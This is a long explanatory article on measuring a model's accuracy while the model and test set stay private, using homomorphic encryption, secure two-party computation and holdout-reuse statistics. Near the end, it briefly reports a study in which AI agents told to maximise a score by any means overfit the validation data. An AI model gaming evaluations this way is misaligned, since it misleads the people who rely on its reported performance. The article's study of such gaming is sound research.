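# Measuring a model's accuracy without revealing the model or the test set: homomorphic encryption and secure two-party computation

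## The problem and the cryptographic tools

Private accuracy measurement lets two parties learn how often a machine-learning model gives the right answer when one party holds the model, the other holds the test questions and answers, and neither wants to show its part to the other. The first proposals date from 2018. The central method combines homomorphic encryption (HE), which lets a party compute on data it cannot read, with secure two-party computation (2PC), which lets two parties compute an agreed result from their private inputs without learning anything else.

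Suppose a hospital is considering buying a diagnostic model and first wants to know how often the model would agree with its radiologists. It has 1,000 chest scans, each with a diagnosis that the radiologists have confirmed. The vendor is the model owner and wants to keep the model's weights, the numbers set by training, secret. The hospital is the verifier, and its scans with their true labels are the test set. A regulator or an auditor could also be the verifier.

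A classifier turns each input into a list of class scores, one number per possible class, and the class with the largest score is the predicted label. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the list has ten entries. Mann, Weinert and colleagues, in *Towards Practical Secure Neural Network Inference*, a survey of the field, define accuracy as the share of inputs for which the model's result is correct. With n items in the test set, true labels yᵢ and predicted labels ŷᵢ:

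accuracy = (1/n) × (number of items i for which ŷᵢ = yᵢ)

If the model's predictions match the radiologists' diagnoses on 912 of the 1,000 scans, its accuracy is 0.912. The calculation is simple, but someone has to bring the model, the scans and the diagnoses together to do it.

For the hospital, handing over the scans is partly a legal problem. Patient data fall under laws such as HIPAA in the United States and the GDPR in Europe, as Baranski (2024) points out in *A Survey on Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning Inference*. It would also spoil the test, since a vendor that has seen the test set can tune a model to it. The vendor would lose commercially by handing over its model. Owners put expertise, data and computing time into their models, as Segal, Adi and colleagues (2021) note in *Fairness in the Eyes of the Data*. Whoever receives the weights can easily copy them, and the vendor cannot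 take them back.

### Three arrangements without cryptography

*Gimme That Model!* (Amorós, Hafiz and colleagues, 2020) examines how far the buyer and seller of a trained model can get by ordinary means. One of the paper's example buyers is a carmaker that can't rely on renting access online because a car may lose its internet connection, so it needs a vision model on board. The paper goes through three arrangements, all of which also apply to the hospital.

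If the hospital pays before receiving the model, the vendor might deliver one that is badly tuned or was never trained at all. The vendor could instead deliver first and let the hospital run its own test, but the hospital could then report that the model does not suit its needs, refuse to pay and keep using its copy.

The remaining option is a trial in which the hospital sends its scans without the diagnoses, the vendor sends back predictions, and the hospital counts the matches. The weights and diagnoses stay private, but the vendor sees the scans. The hospital also cannot tell whether the predictions came from the model. A vendor with a poor model could pay people to label the scans by hand and return their answers as the model's.

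Encryption fixes this third arrangement. If the vendor receives encrypted scans that its model can process but no person can read, it cannot have human labellers label them. Amorós and colleagues base a nine-step purchase protocol on this idea.

### The trusted third party as a yardstick

The problem is easy to solve if the hospital and the vendor both completely trust a third party. The hospital gives this party the test set, the vendor gives it the model, and it runs the model on the test set, announces the accuracy (0.912, for example) and destroys everything. Segal and colleagues list the duties of such a party: store both inputs, check that they have the right size for the computation, carry it out, and send each side its own output. Few hospitals and vendors will find a party they both trust this much, but cryptographers use an imaginary one to define security.

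*A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek, 2018) presents a definition of security that compares two worlds. In the ideal world, the parties send their inputs to a trusted party and get back the result. In the real world, they only exchange messages with each other. A protocol is secure if anything an attacker can achieve in the real world, it could also achieve in the ideal one. This definition avoids the need to list every forbidden outcome, since nobody could be sure that such a list was complete.

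To prove that a protocol meets the standard, cryptographers construct a simulator, an algorithm that gets only one party's input and output and must produce a fake version of that party's view of the protocol. The view consists of the party's input, its random choices and every message it received. No efficient procedure should be able to distinguish the fake view from a real one. If the vendor could have made up all the hospital's messages knowing only its own model and the score, then the vendor learned nothing more from them.

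The standard allows the agreed output to leak information. With a test set of one scan, for example, the vendor learns from a score of 1 that its predicted label is the true one. The standard also allows false inputs. A vendor could give the trusted party a better model than the one it means to deliver, and it could do the same in a protocol that perfectly imitates the trusted party.

How hard the standard is to meet depends on how the parties may behave. A semi-honest party follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn more than it should from what it receives. A malicious party may depart from the protocol in any way, for instance by sending malformed messages to elicit a reply that leaks information or to change the result. A proof of security against malicious parties must establish secrecy and also show that the honest party's output is one the trusted party could have given. Such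 protocols normally provide only what Evans and colleagues call security with abort, which allows a malicious party to receive the result first and then quit, so that the other party gets no result.

Mann and colleagues found that most research on private prediction assumes both parties are semi-honest. One system they describe, MUSE, is designed for a malicious client and a semi-honest server, on the grounds that clients are more numerous and less regulated. For certifying models, Segal and colleagues instead assume a malicious model owner and a semi-honest regulator. Their assumption suits accuracy measurement better because the owner profits directly from a wrong score, though a verifier that hopes to copy the model also has a motive to cheat.

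### Homomorphic encryption

An HE scheme works in four steps. The verifier generates a secret key, which it keeps, along with public keys that it sends to the model owner. It encrypts its scans. The model owner evaluates its model on the ciphertexts (the encrypted values) and obtains ciphertexts of the class scores, which it cannot read either. The verifier decrypts those. If f is the model and x a scan, then

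Dec(Eval(f, Enc(x))) = f(x)

Rivest, Adleman and Dertouzos proposed homomorphic encryption in the 1970s. Schemes that could either add or multiply encrypted numbers soon followed. In 2009, Craig Gentry found the first scheme that could do both without limit, which is enough to build any finite computation. Kun (2026), in *Updates on HEIR, the homomorphic encryption compiler project*, says that unless someone breaks the cryptography, the computer running the program gets no information about the inputs, the outputs or anything in between. HEIR is Google's tool for translating ordinary programs, including small trained models, into programs that run on encrypted data.

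This guarantee protects the verifier's data. The model owner protects its weights by keeping them on its own machine, but this protection is less complete. The ciphertexts the owner returns can leak information about the computation that produced them unless the owner takes extra steps to hide it.

The main technical obstacle is noise. Every ciphertext contains a small random error, which the scheme needs to be secure, and computation makes the error grow. In a simplified example that omits the encryption itself, a scheme stores an integer m as 1,000 × m plus a small error, and decrypts by dividing by 1,000 and rounding. The number 3 might become 3,004, and 5 might become 4,998. Their sum, 8,002, decrypts to 8 with an error of only 2. Their product, divided by 1,000 to restore the scale, is about 15,014, which decrypts to 15 with an error of 14. Squaring this and rescaling gives about 225,420,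 which still decrypts correctly to 225, but the error has grown to 420. Multiplying again by the stored 3 gives about 677,162, which decrypts to 677 instead of the correct 675.

Real schemes behave in the same way with much larger numbers. BFV (Brakerski, Fan and Vercauteren), one of the most common, works on polynomials, usually of degree above 4,096, with coefficients modulo a number above 2⁶⁰. *Porcupine* (2021), which presents a compiler for BFV programs, gives the rule of thumb that additions add to the noise and multiplications multiply it. Designers therefore watch the multiplicative depth, which is the length of the longest chain of multiplications that feed into one another. A model owner who knows the network's depth in advance can choose parameters that leave enough room for the noise. Otherwise the owner needs bootstrapping, a slow process that resets the noise by running the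 scheme's own decryption under encryption. Each layer of a neural network adds to the multiplicative depth, so deep networks take a lot of computation.

Packing offsets some of the extra computation. One ciphertext can hold thousands of numbers in separate slots, and a single operation acts on all of them at once. Suppose four slots hold the pixel values (1, 2, 3, 4) and the model owner's weights are (2, 0, 1, 5). One multiplication gives (2, 0, 3, 20). The schemes also allow rotation, which shifts every value by the same number of slots. Adding a copy rotated by two places gives (5, 20, 5, 20), and adding a copy of that result rotated by one place gives 25 in every slot, which is the weighted sum of the pixels. Weighted sums make up most of a neural network's computation. The slots can also hold values from different scans, so one run of the model can process a whole batch of test items.

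Microsoft warns in the documentation for version 4.3 of SEAL, its HE library, that comparing or sorting encrypted values is in most cases not feasible, and that encrypted data are many times larger than the originals. A neural network needs comparisons between its layers, where a typical step replaces every negative number with zero. Measuring accuracy also requires comparisons to find the largest class score and to check whether the predicted label equals the true one.

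The choice of scheme also affects accuracy and security. BFV computes exactly on integers. CKKS (Cheon, Kim, Kim and Song) computes on real numbers and treats the noise like a rounding error, so its results are approximate. Microsoft recommends it for machine learning, but the approximation could change a prediction when two class scores are very close. *HECO* (2022), a paper on another HE compiler, points to attacks that recover the secret key from the noise left in decrypted CKKS results, so a verifier has reason not to share its raw decrypted scores with anyone. ISO/IEC has drafted one part of an international standard for BFV and its relative BGV, and another for CKKS. Voting on the CKKS draft closed in March 2026.

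The security of BFV and CKKS rests on the difficulty of Ring-LWE, which is roughly the problem of solving a large system of equations that contain small errors and have a good deal of algebraic structure. In November 2026 Anthropic reported a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE far faster than any earlier method for large enough instances, but it found no better attack for ordinary computers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, concludes that the new attack needs vastly more computation than the old ones against the current US standards for encryption and signatures. That conclusion does not automatically apply to HE, which uses much larger parameters. A hospital whose scans must stay secret for decades has reason to follow this research, because a vendor can store ciphertexts today and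 attack them later.

### Secure two-party computation

In 2PC, both parties compute throughout and exchange messages as they go. The simplest method is additive secret sharing, which splits a value into two random-looking parts. To share the number 7 modulo 100, we give one party a random number, say 62, and the other 45, because 62 + 45 = 107, which reduces to 7. Neither part alone reveals anything about the secret. We can share 5 in the same way as 91 and 14. The parties can then add the two secrets without exchanging any messages. Each adds the parts it holds, so the first gets 62 + 91 = 153, which reduces to 53, and the second gets 45 + 14 = 59. These two results are shares of the sum, since 53 + 59 = 112, which reduces to 12.

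Multiplying two shared secrets takes communication and some preparation. The parties begin with shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c, which neither of them knows. Say a = 3, b = 4 and c = 12. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5, they jointly reveal d = x − a = 4 and e = y − b = 1. Here a and b serve as masks: because they are random, the differences disclose nothing about x and y. The product is then

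x·y = c + d·b + e·a + d·e = 12 + 16 + 3 + 4 = 35

and since d and e are now public, each party can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. The parties must throw the triple away after one use. If a masked two secrets, the difference between the two revealed values would equal the difference between the secrets.

Such triples can be prepared by oblivious transfer (OT). A sender holds two messages and a receiver picks one; the receiver learns nothing about the other message, and the sender does not learn which one the receiver took. This is enough to build any secure computation. Suppose the sender has a secret bit u and the receiver a secret bit v, and they want shares of "u AND v". The sender picks a random bit r and offers two messages: r itself, and r flipped if u is 1. The receiver takes the first if v is 0 and the second if v is 1. The bit it receives differs from r exactly when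 u and v are both 1, so that bit and r are shares of the answer. Each transfer requires slow public-key operations, but OT extension turns a small number of transfers into millions with little extra computation.

To use garbled circuits, which Andrew Yao invented in the 1980s, the two parties first write the computation as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, chooses two random keys for every wire, one to stand for 0 and one for 1. For an AND gate with input wires A and B and output wire C, it prepares a table of four rows, each locked with a different pair of keys, one from A and one from B. The row locked with both keys for 1 contains C's key for 1, and the other three contain C's key for 0. The garbler shuffles the rows and sends the tables to the other party, the evaluator, along with the keys for its own input bits. The evaluator gets the keys for its input bits by oblivious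 transfer, so the garbler doesn't learn those bits. With one key for each of a gate's input wires, the evaluator can open one row of the table and get a key for the output wire. It works through the circuit this way without knowing which values the keys represent. The garbler discloses what the output keys mean only at the end.

Garbled circuits need the same number of message rounds however deep the circuit is, whereas secret sharing needs a round for every layer of multiplications. The drawback is the amount of data sent. XOR gates (which output 1 when their two inputs differ) require none, but with a widely used optimisation and 128-bit keys, every AND gate takes 32 bytes. Checking whether two four-bit labels are equal needs only three AND gates, or fewer than 100 bytes, but a whole neural network needs a great many more. The first notable implementation, Fairplay in 2004, took over seven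 seconds for a circuit of 4,383 gates. Evans and colleagues put the improvement since then at more than five orders of magnitude.

HE and 2PC therefore have nearly opposite strengths. HE handles long weighted sums well and needs only one exchange of messages, but it is poorly suited to comparisons. 2PC handles comparisons efficiently, but it sends a lot of data and requires both sides to know the circuit. Amorós and colleagues see that last requirement as a drawback of using 2PC for the model itself, because it would hide the weights but show the buyer the network's architecture, which the seller may have spent considerable resources finding. Predicting under HE and then comparing labels in 2PC avoids most of these drawbacks, because the circuit both sides see in the second step includes no part of the model.

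### Commitments, proofs and enclaves

Neither tool prevents a vendor from submitting one model for the test and delivering another. A commitment addresses this. The vendor publishes a short string that reveals nothing about the model, typically a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model together with a random number. When the vendor later discloses the model and the random number, anyone can recompute the string and compare it with the published one. The vendor cannot find a different model that produces the same string.

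A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing why. A vendor could use one to prove that certain predictions came from the model it had committed to, while keeping the weights secret.

An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. It uses hardware in place of most of the mathematics, so the model and test set can be unencrypted inside it and the model runs at close to its normal speed. Before sending anything in, each party can check from outside that the enclave is genuine and runs the agreed program, but both must still trust the chip's maker to have built it without a flaw.

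## 2018: why the test must stay hidden, and how often it can be reused

*Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (Buchsbaum, Gilad-Bachrach and Lindell, 2018), one of the first proposals to test a model inside a secure computation, uses the Volkswagen emissions scandal as its main example. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had, since 2008, been fitting its small diesel cars with engines that ran cleaner during emissions tests than on most roads. The paper also cites a report that Fiat's emission controls switched off after 22 minutes of driving, while the German test lasts 20 minutes.

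The "lemons" in the title come from George Akerlof, an economist who argued in 1970 that a market can drive out honest sellers when buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones. Akerlof's buyers lack information that the sellers have, but according to Buchsbaum and colleagues, the Volkswagen case was somewhat different. Regulators had the cars, and a different test would have exposed the engines. But nobody can test infinitely many driving conditions, and the engineers knew which few the official test covered. Someone buying a trained model faces the same difficulty, since any test covers only a tiny part of the inputs the model will receive.

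### A perfect score on a known test

Buchsbaum and colleagues turn this into a short lemma. Let T be the task, a rule that gives the correct label for every input in an infinite set X, and suppose there are at least two possible labels. Let S be the test, a finite set of inputs. Then for every probability distribution μ over the inputs there is a model M such that

M(x) = T(x) for every x in S, and μ({x : M(x) ≠ T(x)}) = 1 − μ(S)

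The proof constructs the model M. On inputs in S, M returns the correct label. On all other inputs, it returns an incorrect label, which exists because there are at least two labels. M is therefore wrong exactly when an input falls outside S, which happens with probability 1 − μ(S).

If the vendor knew the hospital's 1,000 scans and diagnoses, it could build a model that looks up those scans and misdiagnoses everything else. The model would score 1.000 but be wrong about almost every future patient, since a new patient's scan is practically never identical to an old one and μ(S) is therefore close to zero. No vendor has a reason to build a model this bad, and the lemma doesn't establish how likely milder cases are. Milder cases can arise without bad intent, because engineers who work towards a fixed measure for long enough may come to treat it as the definition of quality.

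According to statistical learning theory, a score can be trusted even on a known test if the vendor chose its model from a sufficiently limited family, because a large random test set then gives reasonably accurate scores for all models in the family at once. But the hospital would have to audit the whole development process to make sure that the vendor never tried anything outside the family. Buchsbaum and colleagues consider this impractical for contracts and regulation, so the remaining option is to keep the test secret.

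### What an independent test set guarantees

Suppose the vendor settled on its model without any knowledge of the test set, and the hospital drew its scans at random from the kind of patients on whom it will use the model. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, then limits how far luck can move the score. The probability that the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2ε²n). If the hospital accepts a probability δ of being wrong, it needs

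n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

test items. For an error of at most 2 percentage points with 95% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.05, so n is 3.69/0.0008, or about 4,600. The 1,000 scans in our example give a margin of about 4.3 points, so a measured accuracy of 0.912 means a true accuracy between roughly 0.87 and 0.955. The size of the model does not matter, and neither does the number of possible inputs. The lemma is no contradiction, because its bad model depends on S and the formula applies only to models that do not.

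Buchsbaum and colleagues compare three ways to keep the model independent of the test. One is for the hospital to assemble a new random test after each vendor submits its model. This is the safest and most expensive way, because radiologists would have to confirm new diagnoses every time.

The hospital could also hold a one-time test on an announced day, as the organisers of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, do. In 2017 they tested 1.8 million students with seven versions of the exam. Many models can share such a test because their owners fix them all before anyone sees a result. The hospital only has to apply the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of models. For a 2-point margin, the test needs about 4,600 items for one model, 8,400 for 20 models and 13,200 for 1,000. The drawback is that a vendor that misses the day has to wait for the next one, and each new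 date requires a new test.

The paper favours the third method, a secure test, which the hospital keeps hidden and reuses. Secure multi-party computation, the general form of 2PC for two or more parties, hides the test set during the test. Because the hospital never sees the model, it can't push down the price by picking scans on which the model fails. It can still choose a test that is hard for every model, and Buchsbaum and colleagues leave open how to make buyers test fairly. The vendor must also deliver the same model that it submitted for testing, which requires a commitment.

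### How reuse undoes the guarantee

Secure computation hides everything except the result, but revealing the result can make later tests less reliable. Hoeffding's inequality applies to the first model a vendor submits because that model is independent of the hidden test set. If the vendor adjusts its model after seeing the score, the new model depends on the particular scans in the test set, so the inequality no longer applies.

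Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show how much damage this can do with an attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits k sets of random yes-or-no answers and looks at the scores. By luck, about half of them score 50% or better. The attacker keeps those and takes a majority vote among them. Each agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these slight advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount proportional to √(k/n), where n is the number of hidden labels. With 1,000 random submissions and 4,000 hidden labels, it comes to about 61%, although the answers are no better than chance on any other data.

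Encrypting the scans does not prevent this attack. Without seeing a scan, a vendor could submit models that compute a random-looking but repeatable label from each scan's pixels, then submit the majority vote of those that happened to score well. The attack takes only two rounds, since only the last submission depends on earlier scores. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) puts the worst-case error for k questions fixed in advance at the order of √(log k / n), and one further round of questions raises it to the order of √(k / n).

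### The Threshold algorithm

Buchsbaum and colleagues respond by giving vendors less information. Their Threshold algorithm answers only "pass" or "fail", and adds random noise before it decides. Its inputs are a pass mark ρ, the number k of models to test, and two privacy parameters; we can call these ε′ and δ′ to keep them apart from the ε and δ above. It sets a noise scale

σ = √(32·k·ln(1/δ′)) / ε′

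and then treats every model in the same way:

1. It counts the model's correct answers on the n test items.
2. It adds two random numbers from Laplace distributions, which have a sharp peak at zero, one with scale σ and one with scale 2σ.
3. It outputs "pass" if the noisy count is above the pass mark, and "fail" otherwise.

The noise makes the answers differentially private. If the hospital replaced any one scan in the test set, the probability of any given series of answers would change by at most a factor of e^ε′, plus δ′. A vendor can therefore learn little about any single scan from the answers, and has little chance to fit its model to these particular scans.

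The paper's main theorem states what this achieves. For a tolerance α and a failure parameter β, the verifier chooses ε′, δ′ and n so that

ε′ = α/13

β = (8δ′/ε′⁵) · (ln(8/δ′))² · ln(2/ε′)

n = (2/ε′²) · ln(8/δ′)

Then, with probability at least 1 − 2β, the algorithm passes every model whose true accuracy is at least ρ + 2α and fails every model whose true accuracy is at most ρ − 2α. Models in between can get either answer. The margin is 2α because the noise can distort the decision by α, and accuracy on the test set can differ from true accuracy by another α. The theorem allows k = O(n²/(log n)²) models, so the number of models can grow with the square of the number of items, up to logarithmic factors. The guarantee holds even if vendors design each model after seeing all the earlier answers.

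The printed algorithm mistakenly compares the noisy count of correct answers with ρ, the pass mark expressed as a fraction. With a pass mark of 0.8 and 6 million items, a model that got only 600,000 right would pass, because even with the noise its count would be far above 0.8. The count should be compared with nρ, the number of items times the pass mark, which is 4.8 million here. The algorithm builds on a textbook routine, reproduced in Wang's lecture slides, for quantities that change by at most 1 when one item in the data changes. A count of correct answers meets this condition, so the noise is the right size and only the pass mark needs correcting.

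The constants are a bigger problem. For α = 0.05 and β = 0.05, ε′ is about 0.0038, δ′ is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ and n is about 6 million. Even then, the hospital's answers are reliable, with 90% probability, only for models more than 10 points above or below the pass mark. A single independent test with the same margin and confidence needs 150 items.

The 6 million items are also enough for only two models. The formula for n does not contain k, but the proof relies on an inequality that does, and with these values it holds for only two. Testing a thousand models on one reused set would take about 420 million items, whereas a fresh test set for each model would take about half a million in total. The reused set would need fewer items only after several hundred million models. The theorem is therefore of no direct use to a hospital, but it shows that a test set can, in principle, remain reliable for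 far more models than it has items.

### Smaller test sets

Much of the 420 million comes from the method of proof. Jung, Ligett and colleagues (2019), in *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees*, observe that the theory had little impact on practice because its bounds improved on using fresh test sets only when the data were enormous. Their proof gives much better constants. For 1,000 models and a 10-point margin, it requires about 275,000 items, roughly half of what fresh test sets would take, and the vendors receive noisy scores instead of just a pass or fail.

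For a hospital with a few dozen candidates there is a simpler method, which needs no noise at all. It rests on an argument that Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, had published three years before the Threshold algorithm. Suppose the hospital tests 20 models one after another and answers each time with an exact pass or fail. There are 2²⁰ possible series of answers, about a million. However cunning the vendors' plan, it can lead to at most one final model per series, and the plan determines all of these models before the hospital gives its first answer. Hoeffding's inequality can cover a million fixed models at once. In the form that Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, give to the argument, k answers require

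n = ln(2·2ᵏ/δ) / (2ε²)

items. Twenty models with a 2-point margin need about 22,000, and each further model adds about 870. If the hospital also stops testing after the third pass, fewer series are possible and about 13,600 items are enough. Dwork and colleagues' SparseValidate procedure uses a budget of this kind, with one limit on the number of questions and another on the number of positive answers. The method assumes that vendors learn only whether they passed. An exact score carries more bits, so it uses up the test set faster.

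The table compares how many test items each arrangement needs. The figures are for 95% confidence, except those for the Threshold algorithm, which are for 90%.

| Arrangement | 20 models, 2-point margin | 1,000 models, 10-point margin |
|---|---|---|
| One test day, all models fixed beforehand | 8,400 | 530 |
| Reused test set, exact pass or fail | 22,000 | 35,000 |
| Fresh test set for each model | 167,000 | 530,000 |
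| Reused test set, noisy scores (Jung and colleagues) | 880,000 | 275,000 |
| Reused test set, Threshold algorithm | 900 million | 420 million |

With its 1,000 scans, our hospital could test 23 models one by one and tell whether each is above or below the pass mark, to within 10 points. With 5,000 scans, it could test 30 models to within 5 points.

Buchsbaum and colleagues wrote that protecting a reused test requires randomness. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues showed when this is true in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* (2026). With noise, a test set of n items can be used to answer about n² questions. Without it, an opponent with unlimited computing power can force a wrong answer after about n questions, up to a logarithmic factor. Against opponents with realistic computing power, a method without true randomness can also answer about n² questions by deriving random-looking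 numbers from the data. So a hospital with thousands of scans and dozens of vendors can do without noise, but a public testing service that receives more models than it has test items probably can't.

For services of that size, the number of items known to be sufficient has recently fallen. In *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that about √k/α + 1/α² items are enough to answer k questions with error α, compared with √k/α² under the older bound. At a 2-point error, the factor multiplying √k falls from 2,500 to 50. The new bound nearly matches the known lower limit, but it leaves out logarithmic factors, so a verifier can't yet use it to calculate how many items to collect.

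A hospital may want more than one number, such as separate accuracies for pneumonia and fractures. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, found that reporting several numbers makes reuse much riskier. If a ranking tracks only the best overall score so far, the number of test items it needs grows like log k. If users can weight several criteria as they like, about log k criteria are enough to make it grow like √k. Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks, using random rules that sent each question to one of two models, followed by a majority vote. They measured the gap between scores on the reused questions and on held-out ones, taking the 90th percentile of trials and averaging across the benchmarks. The gap was 4.1 points when the attacker saw only new best overall scores, and 8.4 points when it saw the task-by-task results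 of every submission that no earlier one had beaten on all tasks.

These are worst cases, and results in practice are more reassuring. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* examined more than one hundred Kaggle competitions in which participants had repeatedly checked their progress against the same hidden data. It compared the public rankings with final rankings on data used only once, and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Bertran and colleagues had AI agents develop models for eight tasks and told them only whether each attempt beat the previous best. These agents did at least as well as agents that saw full scores, so a verifier may lose little by reporting only whether a model has improved. But when the researchers gave agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise the score by any means, the models performed more than 10% better on those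 data than on held-out data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. A vendor whose sale depends on passing has more reason to behave like these agents than most competition entrants do, so a hospital would be wise to plan for the worst case.

### The 2018 experiment

Buchsbaum and colleagues also tested whether secure computation was fast enough. In this experiment, unlike in the rest of their paper, a customer wants loan offers without giving financial records to every lender, and each lender wants to keep its formula secret. They used data from the company Lending Club to train a model of 32 boosted decision trees (small trees trained in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it) with 16 leaves each. The model predicts how much of the loan will be repaid, based on 48 attributes of the customer.

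Three rented Amazon servers ran the model together under a protocol that stays secure if at most one of them is corrupt, even if that one behaves maliciously. This guarantee is weaker than 2PC's, because a hospital and a vendor would have to find a third party that colludes with neither. The run took 15.4 seconds, including 13.5 seconds of interaction between the servers, and each server exchanged about 125 MB with the others.

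The experiment measured the time and traffic needed to apply a model to a customer's data. It did not compare predictions with true labels, compute an accuracy, or include the Threshold algorithm, whose extra noise should add almost nothing to the running time. Buchsbaum and colleagues expect the time to grow in proportion to the amount of data. If the 15.4 seconds were for one customer, as the scenario suggests, a test with 4,600 items would take about 20 hours and generate nearly 600 GB of traffic per server. The 6 million items from the theorem would take almost three years.

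## 2014 to 2020: predicting labels on encrypted inputs

The loan experiment of 2018 relied on a third server that colluded with neither side. With HE, the model owner can compute predictions alone, from inputs it cannot read. Researchers first did this with linear models. In *Crypto-Nets*, Xie, Bilenko and colleagues (2014) worked out how to do it with neural networks.

### A linear model

Suppose the hospital describes each scan by just two numbers, the size x₁ and the brightness x₂ of a spot, and the vendor's model computes two class scores:

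healthy = 2x₁ − x₂ + 4

ill = −x₁ + 2x₂

For a scan with x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 5, the hospital encrypts the 3 and the 5 and sends both ciphertexts. The vendor multiplies the first by 2 and the second by −1, then adds the two results and 4. It now holds a ciphertext of 5 but cannot decrypt it. It computes the other score in the same way and returns both ciphertexts. The hospital decrypts 5 and 7, sees that "ill" has the larger score, and compares this with the radiologists' diagnosis.

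The vendor leaves its weights unencrypted, so it multiplies ciphertexts by ordinary numbers, which takes less time and adds less noise than multiplying two ciphertexts. The hospital finds the largest score after decrypting, so the vendor doesn't have to find it under encryption.

Buchanan and Ali (2025), in *Evaluation of Privacy-aware Support Vector Machine (SVM) Learning using Homomorphic Encryption*, measured how encryption affects the speed and accuracy of a support vector machine, a classifier that in its linear form computes one weighted sum and predicts a label from its sign. One prediction took 0.2029 seconds with encryption and 0.0002 seconds without, about 1,000 times longer. Accuracy was 96.7% in both cases. The test set had only 30 flowers, of which 29 were classified correctly, so the test could not have detected a loss of one or two percentage points. When Buchanan and Ali cut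 the precision of the encrypted numbers to a scaling factor of 10 bits, average accuracy fell to 81.7%.

### Replacing ReLU with a polynomial

A neural network also computes weighted sums, but between them it applies a non-linear function to every value. Without this function, the layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The usual function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged.

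HE offers addition and multiplication, and any function built from these two operations is a polynomial. ReLU is not a polynomial, because it equals zero for every negative number, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere equals zero at only finitely many points. Taking a maximum is just as hard, since max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a). Many image classifiers use "max pooling", which keeps the largest value from each small patch of the image. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) replaces max pooling with average pooling in a 34-layer network, because an average is only a weighted sum.

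Xie and colleagues proved that some polynomial always comes close enough. Let N be a network whose non-linear functions are all continuous, and let its inputs lie in a closed and bounded range, as pixel values do. Then for every ε > 0 there is a polynomial P such that

‖N(x) − P(x)‖ < ε for every input x in the range

This follows from the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a result on approximating continuous functions. But the theorem does not limit the degree of P, and a high degree makes the computation slow.

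A vendor can keep the degree low by accepting a rougher fit. Between −1 and 1, the quadratic with the smallest maximum error for ReLU is

x²/2 + x/2 + 1/16

The quadratic differs from ReLU by at most 1/16 in that range. Outside the range, the error can be large. For x = −10, ReLU gives 0 and the quadratic gives about 45. *Stabilizing Inputs to Approximated Nonlinear Functions for Inference with Homomorphic Encryption* (2019) points out that batch normalisation, a common step that recentres the values inside a network, doesn't force them all into a fixed range. A few values outside it can then cause a wrong prediction. The vendor can't notice this during the test because it can't read the values.

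The alternative is to train the network with a simple polynomial from the start, so nothing has to be approximated. Gilad-Bachrach, Dowlin and colleagues (2016), in *CryptoNets*, put the theory of 2014 into practice this way. Their network reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images, and squares each value where an ordinary network would apply ReLU. In the form that *nGraph-HE* (2018) gives, the first layer turns the 784 pixels into 845 values and squares them, the second reduces these to 100 values and squares them, for a total of 945 squarings, and the third computes ten class scores. The network got 99% of the digits right.

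Hesamifard, Takabi and Ghasemi (2017), in *CryptoDL*, fitted low-degree polynomials to ReLU and two other common functions, then trained networks that used the polynomials instead. These networks reached 99.52% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.77% for the best network without encryption, and 91.5% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Classifying photographs takes far more computation than classifying digits. In *Towards the AlexNet Moment for Homomorphic Encryption* (2018), the digit network multiplies a ciphertext by a weight 46,000 times and a ciphertext by another ciphertext 1,520 times. For the CIFAR-10 network, the counts are about 7 million and 57,344.

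### How depth sets the encryption parameters

If every layer applies a polynomial of degree d, a network with l layers computes a polynomial of degree dˡ. Ten layers of squaring give degree 1,024. Each squaring doubles the exponent, so computing x¹⁰²⁴ takes only ten multiplications in a row, but each one adds to the noise. Xie and colleagues therefore advised using few layers. A vendor with a deep network could use it to label a large amount of unlabelled data, then train a shallow network on those labels.

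The vendor has to count the multiplications before anyone encrypts anything. In the CKKS scheme, a ciphertext consists of polynomials whose coefficients are numbers modulo a very large number Q, and each multiplication uses up part of Q. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) runs a digit-recognition network with three layers of weighted sums and two rounds of squaring, which uses five levels of multiplication. Each extra level needs a larger Q, which weakens the encryption unless the polynomials also get longer, and longer polynomials slow down every operation.

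Ke and colleagues list several equally secure parameter sets, including one with polynomials of degree 4,096 and a 108-bit modulus and another with polynomials of degree 16,384 and a 437-bit modulus. If each multiplication uses 40 bits, a common setting, the smaller modulus allows about two levels of multiplication and the larger about ten, or fewer if the scheme reserves some bits for other purposes. Buchanan and Ali found that raising the permitted depth from one to seven increased prediction time from 0.64 to 1.53 seconds, while making the polynomials eight times as long increased it from 0.64 to 5.1 seconds.

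Networks with dozens of layers use up any practical modulus, so the owner must restore it by bootstrapping. For ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, Ke and colleagues replace ReLU with a polynomial of degree 59. Evaluating the polynomial once uses seven levels of the modulus, and the network needs 19 bootstraps per image.

### Packing a test set

Most research on encrypted prediction has focused on answering one customer's query quickly. A verifier has hundreds or thousands of inputs ready at once and only cares how long the whole batch takes. Packing works best in this case.

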